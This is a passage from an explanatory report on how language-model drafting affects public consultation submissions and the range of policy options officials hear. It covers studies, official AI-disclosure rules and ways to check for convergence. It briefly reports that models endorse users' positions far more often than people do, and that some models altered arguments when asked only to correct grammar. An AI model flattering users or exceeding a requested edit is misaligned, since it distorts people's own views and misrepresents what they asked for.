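The most plausible explanation is that a model tends to present both sides when the prompt does not indicate the user's view, and argues firmly when it does. Other evidence fits this explanation. When Kim and colleagues gave models only a debate question, the models' essays took a strong position less often than people's did. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found that models nearly always argued in the direction a request implied. Models may also agree with users too readily. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, a 2026 study in *Science* found that 11 models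 endorsed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did.

Given how they were measured, both results could also be true of the same group. If a model turned some mild opinions into neutral essays and made the remaining opinions sound stronger, there would be more neutral essays and more extreme ones.

In a consultation, a model might draft balanced letters for undecided people and uncompromising ones for people with a view. Officials could then miss the residents in between, whose positions are often the possible compromises. For example, some residents might dislike a congestion charge but accept it if it ended at six in the evening. Researchers could test whether telling the model the writer's position causes this difference by giving everyone the same question and randomly deciding whose position the model is told before it drafts.

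### From paid participants to policy staff

These writers were members of the public taking part in research, often for a small payment. They are more like residents answering a consultation alone than civil servants or policy analysts. Even residents have more at stake, because study participants won't have to live with the policies they write about. Röttger and colleagues note that people may check drafts more carefully when the personal or professional stakes are higher.

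Expertise does not generally remove anchoring. In a 1987 experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents who toured the same house valued it more highly if they had seen a higher asking price.

The closest evidence on professional writing comes from scientific reviewers. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers have good reason to be careful, because the conference forbids them to generate reviews with AI and senior colleagues can see their names. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers for which Pangram, the detector used in several of the consultation studies, classified one review as human-written and one as model-written.

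The average score was 4.43 in the model-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. (The study's abstract reports a difference of a full point, which the results do not support.) The reviews differed more in what they discussed. Model-written reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, while human reviewers paid more attention to clarity and relevance. Each pair of reviews covered the same paper, so differences between papers cannot explain the difference in focus.

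In a review, as in a consultation response, an expert judges somebody else's proposal and suggests changes. The result suggests that even people with expertise and a reputation may not restore their own priorities to a draft. However, reviewers who break a rule against AI may be less careful than most professionals, or may not have formed a view of the paper. The finished reviews also cannot show whether a reviewer accepted the model's points without thinking or came to agree with them.

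When an organisation settles its position before drafting, as the trade associations Colson and Geeson interviewed did, colleagues can compare the final text with what they agreed. They would probably notice if an objection had become conditional support, but a model may still turn their notes into a more confident letter than the members intended. An analyst who starts with a blank page and asks a model for recommendations has no agreed position to compare the draft with, so the findings on lay writers may apply more directly in that case.

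These experiments measured whether people were for or against something, which topics they mentioned or how they came across, but none counted policy options. The share of writers' own ideas that is lost depends on how often drafts omit them and how often writers fail to restore them. If drafts omitted 60% of the ideas and writers restored 23% of those, 0.6 × 0.77, or about 46%, would be lost, which is close to the half assumed in the earlier example about night buses. But the 23% is borrowed from the editing rate in Röttger and colleagues' main study. People might be much more likely to restore a missing demand than to tone down a confident sentence, or they might never notice that the demand was missing.

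Researchers could test directly whether writers keep their own position by asking residents and policy staff to write down what they want from a real proposal, then giving each of them a draft that recommends one of two other workable options, chosen at random. They would count how many final submissions kept the draft's option, restored the writer's own or included both. Some weeks later, they would ask people privately which option they preferred, to separate those who had changed their minds from those who had only sent the draft.

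## Ways to keep the range of options wide

A resident who writes down what she wants before asking a model for a letter can check the draft against her note. She only needs to note that the last bus leaves at 22:40, her shift ends at 23:00, and she wants a night bus. If the draft asks for an exemption for low-paid workers instead, she can see that it has left out her request. If notes like hers led writers to restore 80% of omitted ideas, rather than the 23% assumed earlier, the overall loss would fall from about 46% to 12%.

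No published experiment seems to have tested this advice. The closest evidence is discouraging, because writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study seldom changed the model's version even though they had already written their own. But nobody had told them to compare the two texts point by point.

The note also gives the model local facts, which will probably improve the draft more than a persona prompt would. Writing the note is mainly a burden for people who find writing hard. The Parliament of Australia suggests that people who can't write a submission dictate one to a phone or computer, and a rough transcript would work just as well for the note.

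### Criticism instead of a draft

A writer can also finish her letter before asking a model what an opponent would say, which sentence an official might misread, or which solutions she has overlooked. Her own proposal is already written, so the model can add to it without replacing it. If she wants other solutions, she should ask for several that differ. Even asking for edits carries some risk, since the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested sometimes changed an argument when asked only to correct the grammar.

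Criticism could still make letters more alike. If a model tells everyone who suggests charging cars by weight that the scheme would be hard to administer, many may drop the idea.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that mostly commented on people's writing. Participants wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, with about five minutes for each. Some worked alone, some had one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and the rest had both models at once in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one model focused on counterarguments and persuasion, and the other on logic and evidence. The assistants could read the essay as participants wrote it, and their instructions limited each message to 50 words.

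To measure diversity, the researchers had GPT-5 mini reduce each essay to three to five key points. Software then scored how similar in meaning the points were across essays on the same question, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with the pair. One assistant improved the essays by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and the pair improved them by 0.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

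The rise in similarity with one assistant was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033). The evidence that two assistants are better than one is weaker (*p* = 0.065), although Kumar and colleagues state this finding without qualification in their abstract. The pair also added both a second company's model and a division of roles. Testing a group with one model playing both roles would show which of these mattered. If the division of roles alone produced the benefit, a writer could get it from the chatbot she already uses.

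Only 247 of the 419 recruits produced usable essays. The reported test statistics imply that about 120 of them wrote alone, while each assisted group had only about 60 to 65. If people with assistants failed the quality checks more often, the groups may no longer have been comparable. The similarity scores also combined arguments with stories, so they are weak evidence about policy options.

Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a model is harmless if it only comments. Participants could ask for more than comments, and one who wanted help organising the benefits of following the news received a sorted list of arguments. People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused. One found it distracting when suggestions from ChatGPT and then Claude popped up beside the essay.

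### Source checks and the CRAFT principles

An organisation can add checks that a person writing alone would probably skip. The simplest is to open every source a draft cites and confirm that it supports the claim. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* reports that the Australian Parliament published a submission containing false AI-generated information about a third party. The submission later had to be withdrawn. *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (Downie, 2026) reports that AI-generated fake content also appeared in some submissions to a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation.

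Checking sources makes an unusual proposal harder to dismiss, since officials have little reason to trust an idea that rests on an invented report. But these checks do not reveal missing options, because a brief can cite only genuine sources and still make the same recommendation as every other brief.

Fourie and colleagues offer policymakers a broader set of rules called CRAFT, which stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control means that an institution decides what it will use a model for and keeps the ability to do the work without one. Rigour means treating the output as unverified until somebody has checked it against original sources. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. Transparency means disclosing how the institution used the model.

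Fairness is the principle that most directly affects the range of options. At each stage, staff should identify which groups, ideas and perspectives the model has under-represented and look for them in other sources. This is also the hardest principle to follow, because a reader cannot see what a draft omits. A charity could start by checking which requests in its members' letters are missing from the draft.

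Fourie and colleagues do not report testing the principles. A think tank could test the fairness principle by having some analysts apply it while others work as usual on the same question, then counting the distinct options in each group's briefs. The extra research would take staff time, which the organisation may have hoped to save by using a model.

Disclosing the use of a language model may help officials judge how much independent thought lies behind forty similar letters, but it cannot restore a missing option because it does not change the text. Fourie and colleagues argue that institutions should disclose this use because a policy's legitimacy depends on people being able to understand how it was drafted. They do not consider undisclosed use plagiarism, because a model is not an author whose work somebody could steal.

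### Official rules on model-drafted submissions

Some of the most detailed rules on AI use come from planning authorities, which receive many objections from the public. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals in England, sets out its rules in *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. People may use AI to draft or translate their comments, but must declare it if they deliberately used it to draft or substantially rewrite text. A short statement is enough, but it should explain what the AI did and what the author checked, and accept responsibility for the content. Spelling and grammar tools are exempt.

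An earlier version was more demanding, and Local Government Lawyer complained that its definition of AI was broad enough to cover spell-checkers and autocomplete. A long declaration is a greater burden for a resident who has never objected before than for a developer's planning agent.

It is unclear how many people comply. The Planning Inspectorate's *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications* reported no declared use of AI since January 2024 in one type of application, for consent to construct works. These applicants may not have used AI, or may not have declared it. The guidance dates only from September 2024, so the figure may have come too early to mean much.

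The Scottish Government's *Planning and Environmental Appeals* policy requires the parties to a case to disclose any written submission wholly or mostly generated by AI. Interested parties, such as residents who comment on a case, must do so if AI generated all or a substantial part of their text. The policy also covers images, video and audio generated or materially altered by AI. Anyone submitting AI-generated text must name the tool, and failing to disclose it may affect the weight their submission receives. Highland Council promises on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page that using AI will not itself give a planning application more or less weight. South Oxfordshire District Council similarly asks for a declaration but bases its decisions on the information provided, whether or not AI helped to prepare it. Policies like these give honest authors less reason to hide their use of AI.

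For rare options, the Scottish policy's approach to similar submissions matters more than its approach to disclosure. Officials may treat a large number of substantially similar submissions as one. They try to extract any unique points relevant to planning, but warn that this may be impossible when there are very many submissions. If a resident's model-drafted letter resembles a hundred others, officials could therefore miss the one request she added herself. She can reduce that risk by putting the request in the first line.

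New Zealand's Parliament has no rule against AI-written submissions to its select committees, which examine proposed laws. Its Clerk, David Wilson, says it does not verify submitters' identities either, according to Moskovitz's *The Robots Are Coming For Your Parliament*. This makes it easier to take part, but officials get no information about how submitters used a model.

Since the flood of emails to the Los Angeles air-quality regulator, California has passed a law on AI and public participation, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The February version of the bill, which legislators later amended, excluded AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in several state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) analysis. Under that wording, a program acting alone would have no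 right to comment, but a resident who sent a model-drafted letter would still count as a person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) analysis acknowledges that AI has made it easier for individuals to take part.

England's Planning Advisory Service, which supports councils, has written instructions for AI tools to follow. Its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* tell a model to have the user identify the site and the proposal, to use only verifiable sources, and to avoid generic national arguments. These instructions should make residents' letters more specific. But the guidelines also recommend a length and five standard headings, which could make wording and structure converge. None of the headings covers what the resident would like to happen instead. Adding one that does would take almost no effort, and councils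 can already customise the guidelines.

### What officials ask and whom they ask

The questions in a consultation affect how useful a generic draft is. If officials ask only whether people support an £18 charge, a model can answer as well as a shopkeeper, but it cannot truthfully say how many deliveries her shop received last week. Planning and Environment Decisions Wales, which handles appeals in Wales, advises in *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026) that comments are often most useful when they draw on the writer's own knowledge and experience. An Australian royal commission gives similar advice in RCLAS's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which warns that AI tools may produce generic content.

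Asking people about their experience may bring in new claims but no new options. A cleaner, for example, may know when her bus leaves but not what to ask for. Officials therefore also need to ask what the government should do. The Parliament of Australia tells people that its committees look to submissions for ideas for recommendations. In its *Guide to written evidence* (2024), the Welsh Parliament (Senedd) asks people to outline the actions a committee should take. It also suggests reading other people's evidence first to get a feel for the style and content, but this could anchor newcomers to familiar proposals.

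US agencies received similar advice before ChatGPT was released. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended software that removes duplicate comments. ACUS also encouraged agencies to say more directly which types of comment would help them most, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021).

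Such questions work best before officials have settled on a draft. The Royal Town Planning Institute's *Are we consulting with people* describes England's new 30-month timetable for local plans, under which councils hold a scoping consultation before the 30 months begin and two more rounds later. The scoping round is the natural time to ask for alternatives. But open answers take longer to read than tick-boxes, and a model can invent a personal story. None of these bodies appears to have tested whether its wording produces more distinct options.

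Better questions don't help people who never see them. Officials can find out who is missing by asking respondents how they are connected to the issue. The planning researcher Nader Afzalan suggested to Planning Magazine that a consultation on bike lanes might ask whether the person cycles regularly. If only six of the 4,000 replies to a congestion charge consultation came from night workers, staff could visit a hospital at the end of a late shift to hear from more of them. As in the earlier example of night buses, even twenty letters from a missing group could make a large difference.

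Outreach takes staff time, and questions about identity can discourage people from commenting. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online commenting, told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks deters some commenters, and suggested asking for no more than a postcode. A Sierra Club campaigner in the same article feared that each new safeguard would deter more real residents.

### Hearings and citizens' panels

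At a hearing, an official can ask about options that a letter left out. If a cleaner's letter requests an exemption, asking whether a night bus would suit her better may recover the option that the draft replaced. PEDW warns authors that they may have to explain their submissions and answer questions at hearings, sometimes under cross-examination. This gives them a reason to understand what they send, but it may deter the people drafting help was meant to bring in.

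Officials cannot hear every respondent in person in a large consultation. Ten minutes for each of the 4,561 responses to the London proposals would take about 760 hours. In New Zealand, written submissions usually determine who gets to speak, according to Moskovitz, so someone who sends a generic letter can lose the chance to say something more distinctive in person. Officials could reserve some speaking places for respondents chosen at random. If one respondent in ten had the same idea but left it out of their submission, hearing twenty randomly chosen respondents would give officials an 88% chance of meeting at least one who had it.

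Governments can gather ideas through citizens' panels instead of letters. Organisers choose residents at random, brief them and let them discuss a question, often over several days. A panel of 50 would have a 64% chance of including somebody with an idea that occurs to one person in fifty. Members can also improve one another's proposals, which people who write separately cannot do. But panels are slow and expensive, the briefing can narrow the discussion, and members may consult the same chatbots at home. To find out whether panels widen the range, a government could put the same question to a panel and a written consultation and compare the distinct proposals.

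*Two suggestions for handling a deluge of submissions*, an opinion piece from the think tank The New Zealand Initiative, argues that officials should use a random survey to measure the balance of opinion, because a large number of one-sided submissions cannot show it. Campaigns would then gain less from sending thousands of similar letters, and staff could read submissions for their content. However, the survey would not reveal options that its questions omit.

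### Rare proposals in summaries

Since model-written summaries tend to drop unusual requests, officials need a separate record of them. When New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation reported on submissions about the Regulatory Standards Bill, it separately analysed 1,317 that it had identified as containing detail or unique arguments. The success of this method depends on the initial sorting, which might miss a two-line letter with a new idea because it doesn't look substantive enough.

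A model could instead list every change requested in each submission, with a link to the original sentence, and staff could read the requests that appear only once or twice. The list would include many impractical ideas and some mistakes, so checking it would take time. English councils may have that time, because a pilot of AI summaries produced efficiency gains of around 90%, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). If that means a 200-hour job takes 20 hours, a council could spend another 40 hours on rare requests and still save 140.

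One planning authority in the pilot let people opt out of AI summarising, and staff read the responses of the roughly 5% who did. This respects people's wishes but does little to protect rare options. If five people in 5,000 proposed charging by weight and each had a 5% chance of opting out, there would be only about a 23% chance that staff would read at least one of their responses.

The originals also need to reach the person who decides. The Planning Inspectorate requires councils that use AI summaries to send the originals too, partly because a summary might omit something the inspector should consider. The inspector can then recover a proposal the summary left out, but only by taking the time to read the originals.

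### A check an official could run

An official could run a simple check to see whether submissions are moving towards models' proposals. The procedure and numbers here are illustrative.

1. Give the consultation paper to several popular models and generate 20 responses, each in a new conversation. Use short requests like those a resident might make, some supporting the proposal, some opposing it and some taking no side.
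2. List the distinct proposals in the 20 drafts. Set aside any that the consultation paper already mentions, because people and models will both repeat those.
3. Take a random sample of real submissions, list the proposals in them by the same rules, and calculate the share that also appear on the models' list.
4. Do the same for a similar consultation from before 2022, using that consultation's own paper to generate 20 new drafts.

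Suppose the models' list includes 220 of the 400 proposals in the older sample (55%) and 350 of the 500 in the new one (70%). If every proposal were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point rise would be about 9 to 21 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because one letter may contain several proposals and campaign letters repeat the same ones. Generating the drafts would cost very little, but people would need days to read and classify the submissions.

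A rise like this would show that a larger share of what people propose matches what a model would propose from the same kind of paper, but not that models caused the change. A newspaper campaign could have made the same ideas popular, or the newer subject could have more obvious solutions. Comparing several pairs of consultations from before 2022 would show how much the share varies without ChatGPT. If it often differs by 15 points within a pair, the rise is only weak evidence that models had an effect.

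A rise in the share of proposals that are on the models' list would not prove that officials heard fewer options. Suppose 100 people each make one proposal, and 55 of these are on the list. Next time, the same people make the same proposals, and 50 newcomers use a model and each propose something on the list. The share rises from 55% to 70% (105 of 150), although no option has disappeared. Officials should therefore also count the distinct proposals outside the list, using samples of equal size, because a fall in that number would be much better evidence of narrowing.

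A flat result would not rule out convergence either. A proposal that appears in 5% of model drafts has a 36% chance of being absent from all 20 drafts, so the list will miss some of what models suggest. Today's models may also have learned from published responses to the older consultation, which would make their list match those responses unusually well and could hide a real rise in convergence.
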